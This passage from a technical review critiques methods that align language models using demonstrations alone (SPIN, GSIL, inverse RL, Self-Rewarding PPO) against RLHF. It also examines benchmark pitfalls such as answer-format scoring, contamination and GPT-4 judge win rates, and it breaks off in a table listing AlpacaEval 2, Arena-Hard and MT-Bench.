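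In the column for preferred responses, a model that matched those responses perfectly would win about 50 percent of the time. SFT, which is trained only to match them, wins 33.5 percent of the time, so at this size its imitation falls well short. SBA wins 57.0 percent of the time, which is more than perfect imitation would achieve with an impartial judge. Either the training produced better responses than the ones people preferred, or GPT-4 picks responses for features that those people did not care about.

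## Claims made for methods that learn from demonstrations alone

SFT can leave a model's output well short of the demonstrations it was trained on, so several groups have tried to learn more from the demonstrations without collecting preference labels. Their methods supplement the demonstrations with either text the model generates or a reward computed from its own probabilities.

Most papers on methods that learn from demonstrations alone report gains over SFT. But RLHF also starts from SFT and then adds preference labels, so a method can beat SFT by a wide margin and still be worse than RLHF.

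### The model's own answers as rejected responses

SPIN, the self-play method that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, works in rounds. The current model $\pi_t$ answers every prompt in the demonstration set. Training then treats the demonstration $y$ as the chosen response and the model's own answer $y'$ as the rejected one, and applies DPO's loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model:

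$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)}{\pi_t(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The new model replaces $\pi_t$, and the next round begins. Chen and colleagues prove that the objective reaches its global optimum only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations.

The loss is closer to SFT than it looks. At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_t$, so the model's own answers are sampled from $\pi_\theta$ and their gradient terms average to zero. The expected gradient is then the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. The two methods differ only as the model moves away from $\pi_t$.

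The proof also doesn't guarantee that the rounds converge. If a round ran to its exact optimum, the result would be

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_E(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

One round of SPIN, trained to its exact optimum, reaches the expert's distribution $\pi_E$ when $\beta=1$ but overshoots it when $\beta=0.1$. For example, if the model's odds of giving one kind of answer rather than another start at half the expert's, one round with $\beta=0.1$ raises them to 512 times the expert's, and the next round overshoots even further in the other direction. Each round multiplies the error in the log-odds by $1-1/\beta$, so the error shrinks only if $\beta$ is above one half. Real training stops far short of the exact optimum, which is presumably why SPIN works with small values of $\beta$, but this makes the method depend on when training stops.

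SPIN also inherits DPO's tendency to let the chosen responses, here the demonstrations, become less likely. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?*, plot this happening during SPIN training. Their alternative is GSIL (generalized self-imitation learning), an earlier method from the lead author of DIL. It scores the two responses separately:

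$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta h(y)+c\big)-\log\big(1-\sigma(\beta h(y')+c)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the log-ratio to $\pi_t$ and $c$ is a constant the developer tunes. Other density-ratio losses can replace the logistic one. With LSIF, $\beta=1$ and $c=0$, GSIL's loss is the same as DIL's, except that it uses samples from the model where DIL uses rejected responses. Using model samples removes the sampling bias described in the previous section, so GSIL is sounder on this point than DIL, its successor.

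Xiao and colleagues report that raising $c$ improves accuracy and suggest that this is because it puts more weight on the demonstrations, but in their formula it puts less weight on them. At $c=0$, the loss raises the probability of a demonstration and lowers that of the model's own answer with equal strength. At $c=2$, the weight on raising the demonstration's probability falls to 0.12, and the weight on lowering the model's answer rises to 0.88 (both in units of $\beta$). If larger values of $c$ help, the benefit may come from suppressing the model's own answers.

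They trained Zephyr-7b-sft, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. Five of the six tests came out as follows:

| | ARC | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 58.28 | 40.35 | 28.13 | 26.82 | 6.25 |
| SPIN | 57.00 | 53.98 | 28.63 | 31.70 | 6.47 |
| GSIL, LSIF loss | 58.79 | 56.59 | 30.40 | 31.09 | 6.68 |
| GSIL, logistic loss | 57.76 | 55.43 | 31.84 | 36.58 | 6.89 |

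MT-Bench is a set of 80 conversations that GPT-4 marks out of ten, and the other columns are percentages. The evidence of improvement over SPIN is strongest for the logistic version. Its lead on HumanEval is eight of the 164 programming problems. On ARC, a test of school science, it scores slightly below SFT, and only LSIF, of the six GSIL losses that Xiao and colleagues tried, scores above SFT. They tuned $\beta$ over three values for both methods and $c$ over three values for GSIL, so each GSIL loss could have nine settings, compared with three for SPIN.

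GSIL's training data may not count as demonstrations, because they were selected using preference labels. For each UltraFeedback prompt, Xiao and colleagues kept whichever of four answers GPT-4 had scored highest, and GSIL doesn't use the other three. This undercuts their claim that GSIL outperforms DPO without needing preference labels. The comparison may instead show that fresh samples from the model make better rejected responses than old ones written by other models.

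A second experiment used Anthropic-HH and Pythia-2.8B. GSIL won about 60 percent of comparisons with the chosen responses, again with GPT-4 as judge. In one published example, a user asks for an executive's home address. The SPIN model offers to look it up, the GSIL model replies that it isn't sure what the user means, and GPT-4 picks the GSIL reply as more helpful and harmless. That reply is safe here, but most people wouldn't call it good alignment.

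### How SPIN fares in other people's experiments

SPIN has become the usual baseline for later methods in this group, so readers can compare several independent runs of it with the original.

| Who ran SPIN | Demonstrations | Measure | Before SPIN | After SPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 50,000 from UltraChat | MT-Bench | 5.94 | 6.78 |
| Xiao and colleagues | UltraFeedback, top-scored answers | MT-Bench | 6.25 | 6.47 |
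| Zeng and colleagues | UltraChat | MT-Bench | 5.37 | 6.16, then 3.29 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tulu-v2-mix | average of four tests | 29.96 | 28.29 |

Chen and colleagues report steady improvement with each round. Their average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six fixed-answer tests, rose from 58.14 to 63.16, while more SFT on the same data brought no gain or made the scores worse. They highlight improvements of over 10 percent on both GSM8K and TruthfulQA. Xiao and colleagues reproduce the large gain on TruthfulQA but find a gain of half a point on GSM8K.

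The strangest result is from the run by Zeng and colleagues, where the second round of SPIN leaves the model far worse than it was before the first. An overshoot of the kind calculated above could explain this, but so could a badly chosen learning rate. In the last row, *Self-Rewarding PPO* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) states that SPIN improves on SFT, but SPIN is 1.67 points behind SFT in the paper's own averages.

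Every outside run of SPIN was done by people promoting a rival method, who had little reason to tune SPIN well and used different data. It seems that SPIN often beats SFT after one round but that its later rounds are fragile. The size of its original gain does not carry over to other datasets.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning goes about the problem differently, by inferring a reward from the demonstrations and training the model on that.

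Zeng and colleagues describe a version that alternates between two steps. A reward model learns to score demonstrations above the current model's answers, and reinforcement learning then updates the language model to raise its score. RLHF has the same two components, but here no person compares responses. They start from an SFT model based on Mistral-7B, use UltraChat as the demonstrations, and report that the MT-Bench score rose from the SFT model's 5.37 to 6.33 after one round and 6.60 after two.

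The lead over SPIN is more than three points against SPIN's collapsed second round, but 0.17 against its first, when both methods have had one round of training. On the first turn of each conversation, SPIN is even slightly ahead, at 6.75 to 6.71. Five of the survey's nine authors had proposed a method of this kind in 2024, so the comparison is not as neutral as one might expect from a survey. It also lacks an RLHF baseline.

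Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), at Google DeepMind, avoid the reward model altogether in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They rework an older algorithm, IQLearn, into SFT plus a penalty. Let $s$ be the text so far, $a$ the next token in the demonstration, and $s'$ the text with that token added. The loss for one token is

$$-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)+\lambda\,\big(v(s)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-\gamma\,v(s')\big)^2$$

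The first term is ordinary SFT, and it is the only term left when $\lambda$ is zero. The value $v(s)$ estimates how well things will go from $s$ onward, and $\gamma$ discounts the future. $v(s)$ can be computed without an extra network because it is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every possible token before turning them into probabilities.

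With that definition, $v(s)+\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the logit of the demonstrated token, so the penalty pushes that logit toward the value of the position the token leads to. If the logit is 5, the next position's value is 4, and $\gamma=1$, the penalty is $\lambda$. SFT alone does not enforce this match, because adding the same number to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities unchanged. The penalty uses that freedom to link each choice of token with what follows it. The quantity inside the brackets is, up to scale, the reward that the model implicitly assigns to the token, so training also yields a reward function.

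This version learns from the fixed demonstrations and generates no text during training. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared it with SFT and with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), in which a second network learns to tell demonstrations from the model's output and the model learns to produce output that the network mistakes for demonstrations. To keep GAIL stable, they started it from an SFT model and kept SFT in its loss. They also added an entropy bonus to SFT so that the comparison of output variety would be fair.

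Wulfmeier and colleagues tested T5 and PaLM 2 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on tasks including arithmetic (GSM8K) and news summaries (XSUM). For T5, they report small gains over SFT across tasks, with clearer gains on arithmetic. Across the whole study, they report performance equal to or better than SFT's, with more varied output. They ran the GSM8K experiment with three seeds and include error bars, which is more than many papers in this field offer. On XSUM, they measure quality with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. A good ROUGE score shows that the model imitates well, and they claim to improve only imitation. Their headline comparisons don't include a model trained on preferences.

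### The change made by SFT as a reward

Self-Rewarding PPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses full reinforcement learning. They fine-tune a base model $\pi_0$ on demonstrations to get $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$, and define the reward of a response as

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

A response gets a high reward if SFT made it much more likely. PPO then trains the model on this reward and can use any prompts, including ones without demonstrations.

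The method is designed to go beyond imitation. It moves the model further in whatever direction SFT took it, good or bad. With the SFT model as reference, the exact solution is $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ multiplied by $(\pi_{\text{SFT}}/\pi_0)^{1/\beta}$ and rescaled. Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 or 0.5, so if SFT doubled the odds of one answer over another, PPO at its optimum would multiply them again by 32 or 4, respectively.

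The demonstrations came from Tulu-v2-mix, a collection of 326,000 examples, and the PPO prompts from UltraFeedback. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

| | IFEval, strict | GSM8K | GPQA, with reasoning | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | AlpacaEval, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 2 epochs | 40.53 | 46.47 | 23.88 | 8.95 | 4.60 |
| SFT, 6 epochs | 35.49 | 29.04 | 16.74 | 9.75 | 4.97 |
| SPIN, first round | 38.73 | 42.99 | 19.87 | 5.81 | 4.29 |
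| Self-Rewarding PPO | 41.37 | 46.93 | 24.33 | 12.47 | 13.23 |

The method gains less than a point on each of GSM8K, IFEval (which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions) and GPQA (which has graduate-level science questions). The gain is much larger on AlpacaEval, where the raw win rate rises by 8.6 points, almost tripling. Correcting for length reduces that gain to 3.5 points, so much of the raw improvement probably comes from longer answers.

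The reward itself gives a reason to expect that. In an early version, Zhang and colleagues gave the reward token by token, and the model wrote longer and longer responses because almost every token added to the reward. To fix this, they gave the whole sum at the end of the response. But the logarithm of the ratio for a whole response is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, and they do not discount later rewards, so the total is the same as before. The change affects which tokens PPO credits and may well make training more stable, as they report, but it doesn't remove the incentive to write more.

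Results on Llama-3-8B are mixed. Zhang and colleagues write that their method beats SFT on all benchmarks, but its GPQA score with reasoning is 18.30, against 25.67 for SFT. The IFEval score improves from 28.30 to 37.41.

Another experiment in the Self-Rewarding PPO paper added 9,000 answers by GPT-4 to the demonstrations and ran SFT again. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 8.95 to 22.63 for Mistral and from 9.48 to 19.72 for Llama. Running Self-Rewarding PPO on top then lowered the scores slightly, to 21.73 and 19.20. A modest set of new demonstrations therefore did far more for this score than the new method did, although the judge is itself a GPT-4 model and may favor answers in its own style. The added demonstrations also lowered Mistral's GSM8K score after SFT from 46.47 to 35.18.

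### Claims against models trained on human feedback

Two older claims went further than beating SFT. In LIMA, a 2023 paper, Chunting Zhou and colleagues argued that a small number of excellent demonstrations is enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about a thousand selected examples. The paper is usually cited for its human study, in which people more often than not judged the model's answers at least as good as those of DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. "At least as good" counts ties in LIMA's favour. More importantly, the two systems had different base models and different demonstrations, so the study could not isolate the effect of human feedback. At most it showed that a strong base model needs surprisingly little fine-tuning to give answers that people like.

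The other claim is about SPIN, which Chen and colleagues say in their abstract can "even outperform" models trained with DPO on extra preference data from GPT-4. In the introduction, they call its results "comparable" to those of models trained on an additional 62,000 preference examples. The introduction's wording is safer to quote.

This comparison is more informative than a win over SFT, because DPO had more information than SPIN. If SPIN matches DPO, which received 62,000 extra labels, those labels added little in that experiment. The result is still narrow, since it comes from a comparison with an offline method on only the Open LLM Leaderboard and MT-Bench. Chen and colleagues describe SPIN's demonstrations as human-annotated, but they come from UltraChat, and Zeng and colleagues note that a commercial language model generated its dialogues. SPIN and DPO therefore both learned from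 a stronger model's answers, and DPO also learned from a stronger model's judgements, so neither learned much from people.

### Equal demonstrations and an equal labelling budget

A fair test has to treat labels as something that costs money. Let $c_d$ be the cost of a demonstration and $c_p$ the cost of a preference label. Two methods have the same budget $B$ if

$$n_d\,c_d+n_p\,c_p=B$$

for both, where $n_d$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of demonstrations and of labels. Equal numbers of examples won't do, because writing a good answer usually costs more than choosing between two. Suppose a demonstration takes ten minutes and a comparison two. With 1,000 hours of labour, the experiment could look like this:

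| Group | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Training | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0 | SFT | 500 |
| B | 3,000 | 0 | SPIN, GSIL or another demonstration-only method | 500 |
| C | 6,000 | 0 | the same methods as A and B | 1,000 |
| D | 3,000 | 15,000 | SFT, then DPO or PPO | 1,000 |

Nearly all the results above compare B with A, which shows whether an algorithm gets more out of the same demonstrations, but not how it compares with RLHF. Testing the claim that imitation can replace RLHF requires comparing C with D. If B beat D, that comparison would be unnecessary, since B spends half as much, but a loss for B would prove nothing.

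All groups should also start from the same base model and have the same unlabelled prompts, since Self-Rewarding PPO and RLHF can both use prompts without answers. The comparisons in group D should be between responses from its own SFT model. If a language model does the labelling, the budget should count both what it writes and what it rates. By that count, GSIL's UltraFeedback data uses a lot of the budget, because GPT-4 scored four answers to obtain each demonstration.

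Neither the four method papers nor the survey reports this experiment. Zhang and colleagues come closest to running the PPO half of it. They ran PPO on Llama-3-8B with a public reward model trained on preferences, and it scored 30.22 on strict IFEval, compared with 28.30 for ordinary SFT, 32.13 for six epochs of SFT, and 37.41 for their own method. But they gave the PPO baseline two passes over the prompts and their own method three. Both used the highest of the three learning rates they tried, so a higher rate might have improved either one. They report no AlpacaEval score for the baseline, although a reward model trained on preferences should help most in conversation. The paper's budgets also leave out the cost of the reward model's preference labels, which somebody else had paid for.

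Zeng and colleagues trained one reward model on UltraFeedback preferences and another on the same preferences plus demonstrations from UltraChat. On RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model ranks pairs of responses correctly, the average score was 71.15 percent for the first model and 72.63 percent for the second. Nearly all of the gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 69.22 to 76.75 percent. The score on difficult chat questions fell by about a point. Demonstrations seem to carry information that the preference labels lack, but the second model also had more data, and the same amount of extra preference data might have helped as much.

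Xiao and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation by Archit Sharma and colleagues that also bears on how to spend a budget when a language model supplies the labels. It found that SFT on demonstrations can produce a better model than preference training with AI feedback, which agrees with the jump that Zhang and colleagues got from 9,000 GPT-4 answers. Both results concern AI labels and may not hold for human labels. A strong model's answers may be more useful for training than its preference judgments, but people often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one.

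## Choosing tests with fixed answers, and what they say about alignment

Many of the scores quoted so far come from tests with an answer key. These tests cost little to run and need no judge, so they make up much of the results tables in alignment papers. But they measure knowledge and reasoning, so a model can score higher on them without giving answers that people like any better.

Xiao and colleagues took the six tests for their Mistral and Llama models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that Hugging Face started in 2023. The leaderboard had two versions with six tests each. ARC and GSM8K come from the first version, and the other four tests come from the second.

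### The six tests

| Test | A typical item | Items | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | a question on an academic or professional subject, with up to ten options | 12,032 | 10% |
| BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) | a short puzzle in logic or language, such as who holds which object after several swaps | 5,761 | 29% |
| MuSR (Multistep Soft Reasoning) | a story of about 1,000 words, such as a murder mystery, and a question with two to five options | 756 | 34% |
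| MATH, level 5 | a hard problem from a high-school competition | 1,324 | 0% |
| GSM8K | a school arithmetic problem in words | 1,319 | 0% |
| ARC-Challenge | a school science question, usually with four options | 1,172 | 25% |

The guessing scores for BBH and MuSR are averages, calculated from the number of options that Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* gives for each part of the test. MATH here means only the hardest of five levels. Other researchers use the name for a larger set, such as the 5,000 problems in Li's (2026) *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, so scores on the two sets aren't comparable.

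On the four multiple-choice tests, a program calculates the probability the model assigns to each option, usually adjusts it for the option's length, and counts the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. Even BBH's object-counting puzzle works this way, with 19 numbers to choose from. Alignment training is meant to change what a model writes, but four of the six tests don't measure that because the model writes nothing.

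On MATH and GSM8K, the model writes out a solution, and a program searches it for the final answer. In one MATH problem, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), three rules define an operation #, and the model has to find 11 # 5. The model gets the point if the program finds the correct answer, 71, regardless of the reasoning in the solution.

A raw score means little until one subtracts what guessing would earn. In Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, the post that introduced the second version, the leaderboard's maintainers describe how they rescale a score $s$ when guessing earns $c$:

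$$100\times\frac{s-c}{100-c}$$

On this scale, a raw score of 44 percent becomes about 15 on MuSR and about 21 on BBH. The maintainers add that few models do better than guessing on MuSR. Xiao and colleagues report raw scores, which make their models look better at long stories than they are.

The number of questions in a test also limits which scores are possible. A GSM8K score from a single run must be a whole number of correct answers divided by 1,319. Thirteen of the eighteen GSM8K scores in Xiao and colleagues' main table fit this rule. Five don't, including DIL's 32.19 percent on Mistral-7B, since 424 correct answers would give 32.15 and 425 would give 32.22. SLiC also has the same score on Mistral, 33.74, for both MuSR and GSM8K. That score matches 445 correct answers on GSM8K, but no whole number of correct answers to MuSR's 756 questions produces it. Typing errors or averaging over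 several runs or parts of a test could explain these mismatches, but the table alone doesn't show which.

### Checking for lost abilities

Alignment papers include these tests mainly to check for damage. Preference training changes the whole model and can make it worse at tasks that the preference data hardly cover. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax.

Xiao and colleagues found large drops in GSM8K scores. DPO lowered Mistral's score from 28.1 to 21.8 percent and Llama's from 46.3 to 38.7. IPO cut Llama's score by more than half, to 22.7. They suggest that DPO and SimPO may be unsuitable for improving reasoning.

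Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, got the opposite result with DPO. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each of five preference datasets, and GSM8K scores rose in all ten cases. Training on UltraFeedback, which Xiao and colleagues also used, raised the two models' scores by 2.3 and 3.7 points. Before DPO, both models had been through SFT on a large general collection and scored above 70 percent. So DPO doesn't always lower a model's arithmetic scores, even on UltraFeedback. The starting model or the training recipe probably explains much of the loss in the DIL paper, which weakens the case for replacing DPO's loss function to prevent it.

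A model may keep its scores on all six tests and still be badly aligned. None of the tests checks whether the model refuses dangerous requests, so two models with identical scores could behave very differently when someone asks for help with a crime. The tests also don't cover win rates, which Zeng and colleagues give as a way to measure models after RLHF.

Small differences in MMLU-Pro scores are a poor guide to which version of a model people would prefer. Hugging Face reports that MMLU-Pro and BBH scores correlate well with human preferences, but this correlation is across many different models, and a larger or better-trained model tends to be better at most things. The methods in the DIL paper all start from the same two models, and for each model their MMLU-Pro scores lie within about two points of each other.

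### The tests left out

Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard v1* lists ARC, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande. The second version replaced them all with MMLU-Pro, BBH, MuSR, MATH, IFEval and GPQA. Xiao and colleagues cite both versions, so they could have run all twelve tests, but they ran six and don't explain the choice.

IFEval is the most important omission because it comes closer than any of the other eleven tests to what preference training is for. Its checkable instructions, such as using a certain keyword or format, directly test whether a model does what the user asked, though not whether the content is good.

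TruthfulQA measures how readily a model repeats common falsehoods, which is also relevant to alignment. The earlier GSIL paper did include it. Leaving out GPQA probably matters less, because most models scored close to chance on it when the second leaderboard opened in 2024.

Djuhera and colleagues ran all twelve tests, so their results show how well one half predicts the other. This table gives the changes, in percentage points, after they trained their two models with DPO on UltraFeedback:

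| Test | In the DIL paper? | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | yes | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| BBH | yes | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| MuSR | yes | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| MATH | yes | +6.7 | +3.0 |
| GSM8K | yes | +2.3 | +3.7 |
| ARC | yes | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| IFEval | no | −0.9 | +7.7 |
| GPQA | no | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| TruthfulQA | no | +3.4 | +2.3 |
| MMLU | no | +0.2 | +0.9 |
| HellaSwag | no | +1.9 | +1.0 |
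| WinoGrande | no | −0.9 | −0.3 |

Similar average gains on the six tests in the DIL paper can come with very different changes in instruction following. Llama gained 1.9 points on average and Qwen 1.4, but on IFEval, which measures instruction following, Llama got slightly worse while Qwen gained almost eight points. DIL's IFEval score could likewise have risen or fallen.

Choosing tests after seeing the results can also make a useless method look good. Suppose a method has no real effect, and its score on each of twelve independent tests is equally likely to rise or fall by chance. If its developers choose six tests in advance, the method will gain on all six about 1.6 percent of the time. If they run all twelve and then choose, they will have six gains to report about 61 percent of the time.

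There is no evidence that Xiao and colleagues chose their tests this way, and some omissions are easy to defend. For example, MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU because the older test had become too easy and contained errors. But their results support a claim about only six tests, and don't show how DIL would have ranked on either version of the leaderboard.

### Scores near zero

Every MATH score in the DIL paper's main table is between 1.25 and 4.68 percent, so each model solved between 17 and 62 of the 1,324 problems. With scores this low, solving a few more problems can look like a large improvement. Xiao and colleagues write that, on Llama, DIL's relative gains over SimPO on mathematics exceed 7.5 percent. On MATH the relative gain is almost 11 percent, but the model trained with DIL solved only six more problems than the one trained with SimPO, 62 compared with 56.

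How the leaderboard scored answers may have mattered more than the training method. It gave credit on MATH only if the model introduced its answer with "Final answer is" and closed with "I hope it is correct." A model that solved the problem but put the answer in a box, as many mathematics texts do, got no credit. The scoring program also rejected some correct answers because it couldn't interpret intervals, matrices or percent signs.

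In early 2025, Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models submitted to the second version with a better program. The scores rose by 4.66 points on average, and those of DeepSeek's models almost tripled. That average increase is larger than the gap between the lowest and highest MATH scores in the DIL paper. Xiao and colleagues used the leaderboard's default settings, most likely from before the fix, so some of their MATH differences may come from how often each model used the set phrase.

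### Right answers in the wrong format

GSM8K has a similar problem. Under strict matching, a program accepts an answer only in the format shown in the worked examples, while under flexible matching it usually takes the last number in the response. Before any further training, a three-billion-parameter model that Li tested scored 10.69 percent under strict matching and 62.9 percent under flexible matching. The strict score alone would suggest that the model can barely do arithmetic.

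Formatting can also create a gap between two methods. In Li's experiments with seven-billion-parameter models, SimPO beat SFT by 9.4 points under strict matching but by only about 0.6 points under flexible matching. The SFT model scored 3.9 points lower under strict matching than under flexible matching because of its formatting, while the SimPO model scored 4.9 points higher. Flexible matching can pick up the wrong number if a model keeps writing after its answer. SimPO seems to have mostly taught the model to present its answers in the right form.

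The way GSM8K was scored could help to explain the losses in the DIL paper. The first version of Hugging Face's leaderboard cut off a model's response to a GSM8K problem at its first colon. A model that began with "Let's work through this step by step:" was cut off before it had done any arithmetic. Hugging Face admits that this unfairly lowered the scores of many wordy models, and some that scored zero on GSM8K later did well on MATH. Preference training often makes models wordier, so it could also make them more likely to be cut off.

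Xiao and colleagues say they followed the leaderboard, but they don't specify which version of the testing program they used. If theirs had the colon rule, part of DPO's loss on GSM8K may come from a change of style, which would leave less of the loss to be explained by the falling likelihood of chosen responses. Rerunning the test without the rule and with flexible matching would show how much of the loss is real. Some of the damage that people blame on chat training in general may also come from a change of style. Hugging Face's staff noticed that chat versions of models sometimes do much worse on MATH than the base models, which they attributed to excessive verbosity.

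Comparing scores from different papers is also risky because testing programs differ. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes an early case in which LLaMA's MMLU score on the leaderboard was well below the one its developers had published. For a fair comparison, every model must go through the same program, with the same examples and the same rule for reading answers.

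### Overlap between training data and tests

If a model has trained on the test questions, or on close copies of them, a high score may show only that it remembers the answers. Researchers call this contamination. Hugging Face replaced the tests in the first version of its leaderboard partly because some fine-tuning datasets included GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Contamination can bias a comparison between methods even when they all train on the same data, because some may benefit from it more than others. A method that copies the chosen responses more closely could also memorise more leaked answers, which would favour imitation-based methods. Developers can test whether a lead came from the leak by removing the overlapping prompts, training again, and checking whether the lead disappears.

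UltraFeedback reportedly took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA. If the copy that Xiao and colleagues used still contains them, they were right to leave TruthfulQA out. The overlap would also cast doubt on the large TruthfulQA gains in the GSIL experiments, which used UltraFeedback too. Comparing the training prompts with TruthfulQA's 817 questions would find exact copies but could miss reworded ones.

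Even without contamination, there is reason to distrust a large gain on TruthfulQA. Djuhera and colleagues also trained Llama on a dataset of only programming tasks, and its TruthfulQA score rose by 9.3 points, compared with 3.4 for UltraFeedback. Programming examples are unlikely to have taught the model which popular beliefs are false, so the score probably depends partly on something else, such as how the model rates different styles of answer. The same dataset raised Qwen's score by only 0.5 points, so the effect varies between models.

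### Where the tests stand in 2026

The leaderboard no longer accepts new models. In March 2025, burtenshaw announced its retirement in a post on Hugging Face's site, where the *OpenEvals* page lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models. Hugging Face's *Official Benchmarks Leaderboard 2026* now combines open models' results on 11 of the company's official benchmarks, including coding, vision and agent tasks.

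Several older tests are now too easy to separate the best models. For instance, LLM Stats' *MATH* page lists a score of 97.9 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini, which leaves almost no room for a better model to score higher. Mistral-7B, however, solved almost none of the problems in level 5, the hardest part of MATH. Whether a test is too easy or too hard depends on the model, so tests that no longer separate the leading models can still be useful for researchers who work with small ones. For a model like Mistral-7B, the easier levels of MATH would be more informative than level 5.

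Newer tests can leak too. There are signs that most leading models were trained on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition that became a popular benchmark. Some researchers therefore test on competitions held after a model's release. Others keep their questions private, but then outsiders can't check the scores.

Alignment researchers have mostly kept the old tests and added to them. Djuhera and colleagues used all twelve from the two leaderboards, plus two programming tests, HumanEval and HumanEval+. The Self-Rewarding PPO experiments used GSM8K with IFEval and GPQA, two of the tests missing from the DIL paper. In March 2026, Li still used GSM8K, MATH, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

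Li trained the models on GSM8K's practice problems, and the methods' scores on that test differed by up to 19 points at 1.5 billion parameters. Their average scores across ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag and WinoGrande differed by less than half a point, and all were within 0.3 points of the model's score before this training. Those three tests helped show that training had done no general damage, but they couldn't show which method was best.

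## Reading win rates given by judge models

Researchers usually estimate how much people would like a model's answers by having a second language model, the judge, compare them with answers from another source. A judge costs much less than a panel of human raters, but its verdicts depend on its instructions, the answers used for comparison, and even which answer comes first.

### From prompts to a win rate

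The researchers choose prompts that the model did not see in training and pair its answer to each one with an opponent's answer. They then ask the judge which answer is better. The win rate is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the model's answer, so a model exactly as good as its opponent should score about 50 percent.

Xiao and colleagues tested their Pythia-2.8B models this way. For the Anthropic-HH conversations, the judge was gpt-4-0314, a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. It received the conversation and two replies, labelled Response 1 and Response 2, and had to say which was "more helpful and harmless". It had to compare them in one sentence, then give its verdict as 1 or 2.

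These instructions limit what the win rate can show. The judge can't declare a tie, so it has to pick a winner even between two identical replies. It also gives one verdict on both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, since a refusal is usually harmless but rarely helpful. Xiao and colleagues write that DIL improves both, but the win rate can't establish that, because a model could win mostly by refusing more often or mostly by being more useful.

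The paper reports these results under a heading about human preferences. People labelled the training data, but nobody rated the trained models' replies. Xiao and colleagues state that GPT-4's judgements match people's, but report no test of this on their own models. They also leave out the number of prompts, the order in which the two replies were shown to the judge, and the length of the replies.

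### What the two opponents are worth

GPT-4 compared each trained model with two baselines. One was the SFT model from which preference training had started, so the win rate against it measures how often GPT-4 prefers the responses produced after preference training to those produced before. The SFT model is a weak baseline, and its strength varies between papers depending on how well it was trained.

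The other comparison was with the dataset's chosen answers. Language models wrote both replies in each Anthropic-HH pair, and the dataset dates from 2022, so the 65 percent win rate means that GPT-4 usually prefers DIL's replies to the better of two replies from an assistant of that time. That is a respectable result for such a small model, but it does not show that the model writes better than a person.

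Researchers can make the win rate easier to interpret with little extra work by having the judge compare each chosen answer with the rejected answer from the same pair. If GPT-4 picked the chosen answer in 90 percent of pairs, its judgments would closely match the labellers', and beating the chosen answers would be strong evidence of better answers. If it did so in only 60 percent, a model could beat the chosen answers by doing well on points where GPT-4 and the labellers disagree. Xiao and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4 picked the chosen answer.

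The judge can check each TL;DR summary against the Reddit post. But Rafailov and colleagues, whose evaluation method the DIL paper follows, found that GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries more often than people did unless it was told to favor concise ones. The DIL paper includes the judge's instructions for the conversations but not for the summaries, so its 60 percent win rate against the chosen summaries could be partly due to length.

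Both sets of win rates compare DIL with its rivals only indirectly, through a shared opponent. If the judge is consistent, the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough conversion to direct win rates. Dividing DIL's odds of beating the shared opponent by a rival's odds of beating it gives DIL's odds of beating that rival. On Anthropic-HH, where DPO beat the chosen answers 59 percent of the time and CPO 63 percent, this calculation suggests that DIL would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons with DPO and 52 percent with CPO.

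### AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench

A shared benchmark fixes the prompts, the opponent and the judge, so scores from different papers are easier to compare. Three are common in work on preference training:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions typical of what users asked Alpaca, an early chatbot | 500 hard requests from a public chat site | 80 conversations of two turns |
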